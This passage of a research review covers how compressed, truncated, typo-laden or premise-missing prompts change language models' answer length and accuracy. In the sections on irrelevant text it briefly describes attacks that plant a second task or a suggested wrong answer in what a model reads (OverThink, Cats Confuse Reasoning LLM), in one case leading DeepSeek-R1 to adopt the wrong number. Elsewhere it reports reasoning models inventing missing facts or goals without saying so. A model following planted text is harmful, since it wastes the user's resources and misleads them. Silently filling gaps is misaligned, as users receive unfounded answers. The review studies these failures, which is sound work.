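The apparent lengthening and then shortening of answers partly reflects the token cap. The L3 average is only 3.3 tokens below the cap, so nearly all the answers must have reached it or come very close. The L4 average equals the cap, so every answer reached it. Across all eight models and five benchmarks, L4 answers averaged 19.8 tokens with the same 20-token cap. Haiku might have written 150 tokens or 400 if the cap had not been lowered.

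The lower cap could also affect the comparison at L1, where answers had to stop at 300 tokens, while answers to whole questions could run to 400. If some L1 answers would otherwise have been longer, the changes in the earlier table understate the effect of removing words. GPT-4o's increase of 0.1 tokens might be larger under equal caps.

### Accuracy at each level

Removing words also cost the models correct answers. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that Adeyemi's program marked as correct:

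| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 41.2 | 25.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.9 | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
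| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.1 | 42.2 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The low scores for the two Claude models on whole questions are mostly an artefact of the marking program, which counts a response as wrong if it finds no answer in a recognisable form. In a separate run, Adeyemi gave the models the same whole questions but told them to end with a line beginning "Answer:". Haiku's score rose from 22.4 to 95.1 percent, and Sonnet's from 36.2 to 97.1. Their apparent improvement from L0 to L1 therefore means little. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored above 89 percent in both runs, so their losses of 15 and 8 percentage points at L1 are more trustworthy.

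The 20-token cap distorts the scores at the other end of the table. GPT-4o and both Claude models scored 0.0 percent on BoolQ at L4, although either always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would do at least as well as chance. The models evidently used up their tokens before giving an answer that the program could recognise.

Adeyemi also left the questions whole and told the models to answer in caveman style. At the mildest level, this cut the cost of GPT-4o and the two Claude models by factors of 1.4 to 2.4, and GPT-4o's GSM8K score rose from 91.5 to 95.6 percent. GPT-5.4 became no cheaper overall, because the instruction shortened its visible answers but not its hidden reasoning. On whole BoolQ questions, its visible answers averaged about 56 tokens, while its billed output averaged about 198 tokens.

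An appendix reports a repeat of the prompt-compression test using LLMLingua-2, the learned compressor, on three models and three benchmarks. At r = 0.5, average accuracy was 15 percent, compared with 53 percent for the L1 filter. One compressed version of the duck problem omits the four eggs that go into the muffins, which makes the correct answer impossible to calculate. LLMLingua-2 also deleted the letters that label multiple-choice options, and accuracy on the school science questions fell to 6 or 7 percent. Adeyemi notes that LLMLingua-2 was designed for long documents and sets of worked examples, not single short questions. The appendix doesn't give output lengths, so it can't show whether learned compression makes answers longer.

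### Longer from two GPT models, shorter from Claude

Zhang and colleagues measured answer length under learned compression. They tested six methods on 13 datasets and, to measure length, counted the words in answers to 1,000 questions.

Of the six methods, KiS rewrites the prompt in simpler words, while SCRL labels each word as essential or not and drops the rest. Selective Context removes the parts that are most predictable to a language model. LLMLingua and LongLLMLingua also use a language model to score words, and LongLLMLingua takes the user's question into account. The sixth method is LLMLingua-2. KiS and SCRL determine how much to remove. The other four methods cut the prompts by half, as did a baseline that deleted words at random.

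| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8 | 74.9 | 124.6 |
| Random deletion | 60.1 | 78.0 | 121.6 |
| KiS | 58.4 | 76.4 | 122.1 |
| SCRL | 57.4 | 75.6 | 121.0 |
| Selective Context | 58.1 | 76.0 | 122.4 |
| LLMLingua | 57.1 | 75.2 | 121.8 |
| LongLLMLingua | 57.7 | 75.8 | 122.2 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 57.2 | 75.4 | 121.5 |

Both GPT models wrote longer answers after every kind of compression, with the longest after random deletion, while Claude 3 Haiku always wrote shorter ones. The changes were tiny. The largest increase was 3.3 words (a ratio of 1.06), and the largest decrease was under four words (a ratio of 0.97).

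The consistent direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven comparisons for each model use the same average for the original prompts. If Claude's answers to those prompts happened to be three words longer than usual, every method would appear to shorten them. Zhang and colleagues don't give margins of error for the lengths, so the differences could be due to chance.

The worked examples show larger changes and give some idea of what the extra words contain. One prompt describes a computer that crashes when two people are logged on, and asks whether Daniel caused a crash by logging on while his sister Claire was using it. Given the whole story, GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes and explained why in 56 words. Given the compressed story, it used 97 words, called Daniel's responsibility only "likely", and ended by advising the children to follow their mother's instructions, although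 the mother gives no such instructions in the original story.

Claude 3 Haiku began its answer to the same compressed prompt by apologising that the text was incomplete and ungrammatical, then restated the story before giving a verdict. The answer was still slightly shorter than its answer to the uncompressed prompt, at 193 words rather than 206, because it left out a longer numbered argument.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPT models, which usually answer briefly, add words to make up for missing information, while compression makes Claude's longer answers more concise. They present this as one possible interpretation, and it rests on just three models. The CAVEWOMAN results don't fit it well. By the estimates above, the two newer Claude models wrote the longest answers to whole questions and even longer ones to incomplete questions, while GPT-4o's answers were shorter and barely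 changed in length.

A small government test also found longer answers but didn't report how much longer they were. *Token optimisation* describes a trial at the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) in January and February 2025. The team compressed ten prompts for GPT-4, using caveman style and LLMLingua-2, and found that longer answers offset part of the saving on input. Defra also tried an "Oreo" structure, which compresses only the material between the instructions and the question. This improved the quality scores for both methods. The scores measured similarity of wording rather than correctness, and ten prompts are too few to conclude much about length.

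### A trial on real instructions

Benchmark questions tend to have short answers. Johnson and Lee instead used instructions from PLEXOR, a working system in which one AI agent divides a job into tasks and passes them to other agents. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned 1,199 instructions to six groups and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an output cap of 4,096 tokens.

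One arm received whole instructions, and three received instructions cut to r = 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The other two kept about half the text on average. The adaptive arm kept more of the passages with a varied mix of characters, and the recency arm kept more of the end of the instruction than of the beginning. This run simulated truncation by removing text at word boundaries, a simpler method than LLMLingua-2, which the software could also have used. The trial therefore did not test learned compression.

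| Arm | Successful calls | Average input tokens | Average output tokens | Ratio to whole instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instructions | 59 | 107 | 916 | 1.00 |
| r = 0.8 | 60 | 88 | 788 | 0.86 |
| r = 0.5 | 60 | 61 | 664 | 0.72 |
| r = 0.2 | 61 | 40 | 946 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive | 59 | 74 | 786 | 0.86 |
| Recency | 59 | 65 | 704 | 0.77 |

At r = 0.2, answers averaged 30 tokens longer than those to whole instructions, which gives the ratio of 1.03. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 1.44, so the data are compatible with anything from a 30 percent decrease to a 44 percent increase in length. Johnson and Lee call the result a qualitative replication of the 38-fold increase, but they also report that it isn't statistically distinguishable from no change, so the trial doesn't establish any increase.

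The drop of 252 tokens at r = 0.5 is more striking but also uncertain. Johnson and Lee's test of the 30-token difference implies a standard error of about 167 tokens, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move that difference. If the r = 0.5 arm varied as much as the r = 0.2 arm, its drop would be about one and a half standard errors. They mark the corresponding cost saving as highly significant, which would require much less variation.

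The ratios are uncertain partly because each instruction appeared in only one arm, so they compare answers to different instructions. For a separate analysis of how similar the answers were, Johnson and Lee also ran the uncompressed versions of all 299 compressed instructions. Comparing answer lengths within those pairs would give a more precise result than the ratio of 1.03, which uses only the averages of the two arms.

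Of the 1,199 calls, 841 failed, mainly because the account ran out of credit. The failures were spread almost evenly over the arms, so they probably don't favour one retention ratio over another. However, the results apply mainly to short instructions, because calls succeeded for 277 of the 400 instructions in the shortest third but only 6 of the 398 in the longest third.

All the "breakdown" and "execution" tasks and a quarter of the "implementation" tasks succeeded. Every other task failed, as you would expect if the program was working through an alphabetical list when the credit ran out. The surviving instructions averaged 76 tokens before compression, compared with 180 in the full set, so r = 0.2 left only about 15 tokens of a typical instruction. Results might well differ for longer instructions.

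### The case for a clarity threshold

Average output fell as r dropped from 1 to 0.5, then rose again at r = 0.2. A clarity threshold may explain this. Shortening an instruction would shorten the answer while the instruction remained clear, but once too little remained to show what the user wants, the model would write more to cover the possibilities. Johnson and Lee place the change from lower to higher cost between r = 0.5 and r = 0.2. They tested no values in between but recommend testing them.

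The best evidence for such a threshold comes from a small group of long answers. At r = 0.2, most answers had 400 to 800 tokens, but 12 had more than 1,200. If the other 49 averaged 600, those 12 must have averaged almost 2,400 to produce the overall average of 946. Johnson and Lee found two common features among the long answers. Some came from instructions that referred to the results of earlier tasks, which compression had removed. Others came from instructions containing lists or sequences of steps that compression had broken up, and the model appeared to be clarifying what the task covered.

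This is a plausible explanation of why some answers run long, but Johnson and Lee based it on a dozen answers they inspected after seeing the results, and they label the analysis exploratory. The rise above the whole-instruction average is also too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for a turning point comes largely from the low average at r = 0.5.

That average may be low simply because cutting an instruction in half can remove half of the work it requests, and less work needs a shorter answer. Johnson and Lee's similarity scores fit this explanation. They had set a minimum score of 0.85 for counting an answer as preserved, where 1 is the closest possible match to the answer for the whole instruction. At r = 0.5, only 13 percent of answers reached that minimum.

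An earlier pilot, with five instructions per arm, produced almost the opposite pattern. Answers averaged 609 tokens for whole instructions, 811 at r = 0.8, 613 at r = 0.5 and 161 at r = 0.2. With so few instructions, one or two long answers could account for the differences, but the pilot does not support the idea that answers grow once enough of the instruction is cut.

### Differences between models and kinds of damage

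Models from the same company don't always change in the same direction. Compression shortened Claude 3 Haiku's answers slightly, while removing small words lengthened Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 5 percent. The length of GPT-4o's answers hardly changed under the same filter that lengthened GPT-5.4's by nearly a fifth. These studies used different questions and caps, so only models within the same study can be compared fairly.

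The type of damage seems to matter too. GPT-4o-mini's answers grew by 4 percent when Zhang and colleagues deleted half the words at random, but roughly doubled in length when Johnson kept only the first 30 percent of a GSM8K prompt. Part of that gap may be because Johnson removed more of the prompt or used different questions. None of these studies applied both truncation and scattered deletion to the same prompts at the same retention ratio, so their results don't separate the effect of where words were removed from the effect of how many were removed.

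Truncation doesn't always make answers much longer. In Johnson's energy preprint, DeepSeek-Chat's answers averaged 777 tokens more for truncated prompts than for whole ones. The same increase would have lengthened Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in the production trial by about 85 percent. The top of the trial's confidence interval, a length ratio of 1.44, corresponds to only about 400 extra tokens, so an average increase as large as DeepSeek's is very unlikely for short instructions of the kind that survived.

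## Questions with missing information and reasoning models

A question can lack a fact that its answer needs and still read normally. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, give this example, in slightly different words:

| Solvable question | The same question with a missing premise |
|---|---|
| A maths contest has ten problems. Each correct answer earns 5 points, and each incorrect one costs 2. Olivia answered all ten and scored 29. How many did she get right? | A maths contest has ten problems. Each correct answer earns points, and each incorrect one costs points. Olivia answered all ten and scored 29. How many did she get right? |

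In the first version, seven correct answers earn 35 points and three incorrect ones lose 6, for a total of 29. In the second, the number of correct answers could still be seven, but it could also be nine, if a correct answer earns 4 points and an incorrect one loses 7.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. Let P be the premises of a question Q, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from them. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set, P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

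|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

Exactly one answer follows from the full premises. Removing premises can't make a new answer follow, so the second number has to be zero. Olivia's score is consistent with several answers and doesn't imply any of them.

Johnson's shortest truncated Python prompts broke off before the task, so the model couldn't know what the user wanted. Olivia's question, by contrast, is clear, grammatical and hardly shorter than the original, so a model can find the gap only by checking whether the question gives enough facts to answer it.

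### Four sets of unanswerable questions

Fan and colleagues built four sets of such questions. The simplest has 50 formulas with undefined symbols, generated by a program, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The team made another 300 questions from SVAMP, a collection of elementary word problems, by attaching the question from one problem to the story from another, so that a story about cookies ends with a question about pencils. They made 582 questions from GSM8K by deleting one numerical condition from each problem, and 58 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by removing a premise by hand. Only the last two sets pair each question with a solvable original, which is needed to calculate an output expansion ratio.

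The team tested five ordinary models and seven reasoning models, all of which newer versions have since replaced. The token counts include reasoning. GPT-4o read the end of each response and judged whether the model had abstained, meaning that it declined to answer because information was missing. These are the GSM8K results for ten of the models:

| Model | Tokens, solvable | Tokens, missing premise | Ratio | Abstained (%) |
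|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 0.89 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 0.95 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 0.66 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 148 | 131 | 0.89 | 53.8 |
| Phi-3-medium | 216 | 210 | 0.97 | 47.8 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
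| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6 |

The table omits the reasoning models QwQ-32B and S1.1-32B, whose ratios were about 2.5 and 2.6. Fan and colleagues report the same average length for both models on solvable GSM8K questions (1,896 tokens) and on solvable MATH questions (5,037 tokens). Two models are very unlikely to match twice, so at least one pair of figures probably contains a copying error.

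Fan and colleagues say that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing. That fits the GSM8K results, but on the harder MATH questions the ratios ran from 1.1 to 3.0. Ordinary models also varied more on MATH. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma-2 wrote slightly more when a premise was missing, while Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 wrote less than half as much. The MATH sample is small, and the reported abstention rates are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the team scored 52 questions rather than 58.

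Most reasoning models abstained less often than ordinary ones, although o1 had the highest rate in the table. On the mismatched SVAMP stories, all five ordinary models abstained at least 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for QwQ-32B.

The formulas produced some of the longest answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 12,911 tokens on these one-line questions. The abstention rates for this set are harder to interpret, because the judge counted any formula with variables as a failure to abstain. But it seems sensible to reply that the value depends on a and b, and equals ln(a + b). Tong and colleagues' scale gives 0 points for silently inventing the missing fact, 25 for openly assuming it, 50 for abstaining, 75 for an answer that depends on the unknown, as this reply does, and 100 for asking the user.

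### A self-doubt loop

Reasoning models often circle around the gap. Fan and colleagues print DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a GSM8K question from which they had removed the discount. It says that Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and asks for the original price. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The model suggests that "last year's" may mean the book was on sale.
2. It notes that the question gives no discount, so there seems to be no way to calculate the price.
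3. It wonders whether the question is really about sales tax or profit margins.
4. It considers that the problem may be incomplete, in which case the price is impossible to determine.
5. It proposes a standard discount of perhaps 25 percent, then objects that the problem doesn't specify one.
6. It guesses that the question may follow an earlier one that gave the discount, or that it may be a trick and the price never changed.
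7. It rereads the question, again finds no discount, and starts over with algebra, calling the original price P.

The model had reached the correct conclusion by the fourth step, but its final answer relied on an assumption of its own. GPT-4o answered the same question in a few sentences, explaining that the discount was missing and offering to finish the calculation if the user supplied it.

S1.1-32B wrote more than 70 paragraphs about the formula ((γ)) + Ξ before giving an answer. They covered mathematical constants, the number of letters in "gamma", positions in the alphabet and Greek numerals. The answer was 63, because γ stands for 3 and Ξ for 60 in Greek numerals.

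Word counts show the same pattern across many responses. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 used "alternatively" 1.7 times per response for solvable questions and 16.9 times when a premise was missing. Its use of "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose from 4.3 to 44.7. The responses were only 2.6 times as long, so these words became almost four times as frequent per token. Fan and colleagues also found that the paragraphs in S1.1's longer responses resembled each other slightly more when a premise was missing.

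Such loops also occur on solvable problems. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports on 960 attempts by a small reasoning model, Nemotron-4B, at difficult competition problems. Longer attempts were correct less often. Among attempts of similar length, the incorrect ones contained more repeated calculations and self-contradictions. A missing premise may therefore be one of several causes of these loops.

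If the question is missing, the model may invent one. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) describes six cases in which DeepSeek-R1 received a problem without a stated goal. In each, it made up a goal in its first paragraph of reasoning and then solved for it. The situation resembles that of Johnson's truncated prompts. The cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Early suspicion without stopping

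Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o find the first paragraph in which a model suspected that something was missing. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 expressed this suspicion in 95.5 percent of its responses but declined to answer in only 16.5 percent. The suspicion first appeared, on average, in the second of about 54 paragraphs. The other three reasoning models in this analysis expressed suspicion in 83 to 100 percent of responses.

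Those rates probably overstate how often the models understood the problem. GPT-4o checked only whether a paragraph expressed doubt about some unspecified condition, and its verdicts varied enough that the team ran each check three times. The team also gives no rate for solvable questions, where a cautious model might express passing doubts too.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, which counted only explicit recognition that information was missing or ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognized the problem in 45.3 percent of unanswerable questions and abstained in 18.6 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized it in 52.9 percent and abstained in 21.1 percent. When the models did recognize the problem, they abstained only about 40 percent of the time.

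Other studies also found that models continue after noticing that information is missing. In tests of small models, *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 47 percent of the text came after the first sign of uncertainty. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information.

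### The role of training

Fan and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded kinds more likely. The usual rewards for reasoning models depend on a correct final answer in the right format. If training doesn't encourage brevity enough, a model can learn to keep exploring. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's responses, could then spread the behaviour to other models.

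To test the second part, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. Afterwards the model wrote longer answers to both solvable and unanswerable GSM8K questions, with a new gap in length between the two, and abstained less often. So a model can acquire the behaviour from very few examples. But the experiment doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1 got it, and the team didn't train a comparison model on 50 responses to solvable questions.

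Comparisons between related models also point to reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large test of whether models know when not to answer, reports that reasoning training improved accuracy but made models worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families and found that the reasoning models had a larger gap between their ability to answer and their ability to abstain. The ordinary versions showed no clear difference in response length between answerable and unanswerable questions, but the uncertainty was more than 700 tokens in either direction, so a large difference is still possible.

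Tong and colleagues provide more direct but mixed evidence on rewards. They first trained two Qwen3 models on their own examples, then applied reinforcement learning using only solvable problems. On their 100-point scale for missing premises, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and the 14-billion-parameter model from 29.2 to 5.3. Llama-3.1-8B, which received only the reinforcement learning, rose from 3.3 to 6.2. Rewarding only definite answers can evidently make a model less likely to indicate that something is missing, at least if it already tended to do so.

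### Tests of newer models

More recent open reasoning models still write longer answers on average when information is missing, but the reported increases are smaller. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters used an average of 1,055 reasoning tokens on answerable questions and 1,261 on unanswerable ones, a ratio of 1.20. The models reasoned longer on unanswerable questions even though the prompt warned that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning as soon as possible if it was.

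In the tests by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking averaged 2,659 tokens on solvable questions and 2,839 on unanswerable ones, a ratio of 1.07. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from the same early-2025 family as the model with the 4.4-fold increase, had a ratio of only 1.54 in these tests. Much of the difference between the two studies' results may therefore come from the tests themselves rather than from progress in newer models. Gu and colleagues included questions on history, science and medicine as well as mathematics, and they had the models choose tokens partly at random. Fan and colleagues had the open models always choose the most likely token, which can encourage repetition.

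Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of these questions to people recruited online and analysed responses from 83 of them. Participants spent about the same time on answerable and unanswerable questions. The contrast with the models is less sharp than this suggests, because the data are consistent with a difference of up to roughly 20 percent and the times include typing an explanation.

Stronger models still often answer questions that have no answer. The leading closed and open models that Gu and colleagues tested abstained between 18.6 and 41.4 percent of the time. Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5 an overall score of 20 out of 100 and eight other models between 4 and 12. GPT-5's overall score doesn't fit its breakdown by type of missing premise, in which none of the six scores is above 11.5. GPT-5 also judged the answers, although human reviewers agreed with about 98 percent of a sample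 of its verdicts on its own answers.

None of these studies compares answer lengths for a leading commercial model released in 2026, so it isn't known how much more such models write when a premise is missing. Even a small percentage increase could add many tokens for some recent models. *OckBench* (2025), which measures token use on solvable problems, now lists averages of 6,700 tokens for GPT-5.5 at its medium setting and 87,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its maximum. A 20 percent increase would add more than 17,000 tokens to the DeepSeek average.

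### Teaching models to stop

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to check for missing information before it starts. Gu and colleagues tested such an instruction and two kinds of training. One was ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and answering solvable ones correctly. The other, Judge-Then-Solve, required the model to begin its reasoning with a short judgment in which it lists what it knows, checks whether anything is missing, and labels the question answerable or unanswerable. If it chooses "unanswerable", it has to stop reasoning and say what is missing.

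| Model and method | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, solvable | Ratio | Abstained on unanswerable (%) | Correct on solvable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 2,606 | 1,687 | 1.54 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| With instruction to check | 715 | 1,047 | 0.68 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,765 | 1,770 | 1.00 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 349 | 845 | 0.41 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
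| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 2,839 | 2,659 | 1.07 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| With instruction to check | 960 | 1,440 | 0.67 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,200 | 1,694 | 0.71 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 343 | 810 | 0.42 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Judge-Then-Solve cut responses to unanswerable questions by almost 90 percent, but accuracy on solvable questions fell by 4 to 5 percentage points because the trained models refused some of them. The trained DeepSeek model refused 7.6 percent of solvable questions, though its share of wrong answers fell from 8.2 to 5.6 percent.

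The instruction alone shortened responses to unanswerable questions by about two-thirds or more, without any retraining. Some of that reduction may be unrelated to missing premises, because the instruction also required the model to answer solvable questions in as few tokens as possible.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward a model for stopping soon after it notices the gap. Suppose its reasoning has n sentences and first identifies the missing information in sentence k. The reward is

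0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that finds the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. In principle, it could also raise its reward by noticing the gap later, but the researchers found that it mostly shortened the reasoning instead.

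This training cut average reasoning on unanswerable questions from 1,261 tokens to 591, and on answerable ones from 1,055 to 689. It lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 percentage points. A plain penalty on length cut reasoning on both kinds of question to fewer than 300 tokens but lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 9 points. The gain in abstention is less certain, since it is 14.7 percent in the abstract and 17.5 percentage points in the main text.

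Another approach interrupts the reasoning from outside, without retraining the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) includes two such methods in its comparisons. Dynasor-CoT relies on the consistency of the model's outputs, and DEER relies on its confidence. Both suit problems where the model settles on an answer. For an unanswerable question, they would have to recognise "I don't know" as the settled answer, but a model that keeps switching between guesses may never settle on any answer.

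### Asking for the missing fact

A model that stops when information is missing uses fewer tokens, but the user still has no answer. Qiu and colleagues trained small models to ask for the missing fact and then solve the problem. A simulated user supplied the fact if the model asked for it. The reward for asking halved with each turn the model wasted before asking, and the model was penalized for requesting information already in the question. Half of the training problems were complete, so always asking would have been a poor strategy.

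On GSM8K questions with a missing fact, training improved Qwen2.5-1.5B the most. The share of gaps it identified rose from 4.6 to 90.8 percent, the share of problems it eventually solved rose from 1.8 to 61.6 percent, and its average response fell from 810 tokens to 479. Training also shortened Qwen3-1.7B's average response from 1,271 tokens to 376 and raised its success rate from 41.3 to 72.8 percent. Without training, a prompt warning about missing information cut that model's average response to 744 tokens and raised its success rate to 66.7 percent. Qiu and colleagues report that training did not reduce accuracy on complete problems and improved it by up to 7 percent on standard GSM8K.

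The simulated user makes the task easier than it might be in practice. Models had up to four turns. If they tried to solve an incomplete problem, they received negative feedback that could prompt them to ask for the missing information, whereas a real user might accept the wrong answer.

Tong and colleagues also give the highest reward for asking for the missing information, less for an answer that depends on the unknown, and less still for abstaining. With this training, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on missing-premise questions, compared with 8.7 after training on solvable problems alone. Its GSM8K accuracy was lower, at 91.5 percent compared with 93.9. They didn't report answer lengths. In a smaller experiment, increasing the share of training questions with missing premises from 10 to 50 percent raised the missing-premise score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K from 92.5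 to 82.1 percent.

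## Typos, irrelevant text and deliberate lengthening

Damage can also change or add text instead of removing it. A maths problem with a few misspelled words, or with an irrelevant remark about cats at the end, usually still contains every fact needed to answer it. If a model writes a longer answer to such a problem, it can't be because the problem has no answer, as it might be when a premise is missing.

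Irrelevant text sometimes lengthens answers and sometimes shortens them. The large, consistent increases occur when someone plants a second task in the material a model reads.

### Typing errors

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged questions from four benchmarks, including BoolQ and GSM8K. They replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, swapped adjacent letters, or added fillers such as "um". With one word in ten affected, Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5 percent to 70.6 percent with neighbouring-key typos and to 56.9 percent with swapped letters, but barely changed with fillers.

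Wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning than without it. Its average score across the four benchmarks fell from 90.5 to 75.8 percent with reasoning set to high, and from 90.8 to 81.5 percent with reasoning off. The study's main measure is accuracy, not the length of the reasoning. An older benchmark, *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024), also examines whether typos disrupt step-by-step reasoning. There appears to be no study that compares answer lengths with and without ordinary typos.

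The effect of typos on answer length is hard to predict. A typo splits a word into more and rarer tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that these fragments draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention. A model might therefore write more while working out what the words mean. But *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B scored 93.5 percent on GSM8K when correctly spelled words in its input were split in odd places, down from 94.1 percent normally. The odd splits alone did little harm, though the model's accuracy fell sharply when the text contained extra noise characters.

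Some typos also destroy information. A word with two letters swapped is usually recognisable, but swapping the digits of 16 gives 61. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the GSM8K failures to damaged numbers, so a future study of length would need to separate typos in words from typos in numbers.

*NumPert* (2025) tests fact-checking on claims with altered numbers. When the numbers were approximated, Qwen3-32B used an average of 1,265 reasoning tokens when its verdict was wrong and 371 when it was right. But both groups had altered numbers, and the prompts with wrong verdicts were about 65 percent longer, so the comparison doesn't show how altering a number affects length.

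### A single irrelevant sentence

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added short texts to the end of 225 maths problems. One text was general advice about saving money, another was trivia about cats, and the third was a question suggesting a particular answer. The team had selected them because they caused mistakes in earlier tests, so they aren't typical stray sentences. The table shows how often the answer to the altered problem exceeded a given multiple of the original length:

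| Length compared with the original | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 times | 26.4% | 16.8% | 28.0% | 42.2% |
| More than 2 times | 9.9% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| More than 4 times | 1.3% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 15.3% |

These shares are hard to interpret because reasoning models can write answers of quite different lengths to the same prompt. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often a second answer to the unaltered problem would exceed the same limits. Suppose, for illustration, that the lengths of answers to the same problem follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.5. A second answer would then be more than 1.5 times as long as the first in 24 percent of cases, more than twice as long in 11 percent, and more than four times as long in just under 1 percent. These percentages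 are close to o1's, even though they assume no sentence was added to the problem.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the distilled model's 15.3 percent, because one standard deviation would have to be a factor of about 2.6. The added sentences probably lengthened some of its answers.

In one printed example, DeepSeek-R1 used 2,346 tokens on a geometry problem and 16,420 when the problem ended with a suggested wrong answer. The longer response ran into contradictions and then adopted the suggested number. A suggestion like this isn't really irrelevant, since it gives the model a wrong answer to reconcile with the facts.

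The effect on correctness is also smaller than the headline result suggests. DeepSeek-R1's reported error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, but the second figure includes every problem on which at least one of the three texts led to an error. If 1.5 percent is the rate for a single attempt, three attempts at the unaltered problem could produce at least one error up to 4.4 percent of the time. Separately, the money advice multiplied DeepSeek-R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested answer multiplied it by 2.0. The cat trivia had no effect on that model and multiplied the distilled model's rate by 1.24, although the abstract states that it more than doubles the chance of an error.

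Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, tested the method on o1 with factual questions. Average reasoning length rose from 920 to 1,610 tokens, a ratio of 1.75, though their table lists the ratio as 1.2. Accuracy fell from 100 to 80 percent.

### Long irrelevant passages

Much longer additions can have the opposite effect. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each problem. These are their results for five reasoning models on 400 Olympiad-level maths problems:

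| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | With Shakespeare | Ratio | Accuracy, problem alone | With Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 0.57 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 0.68 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
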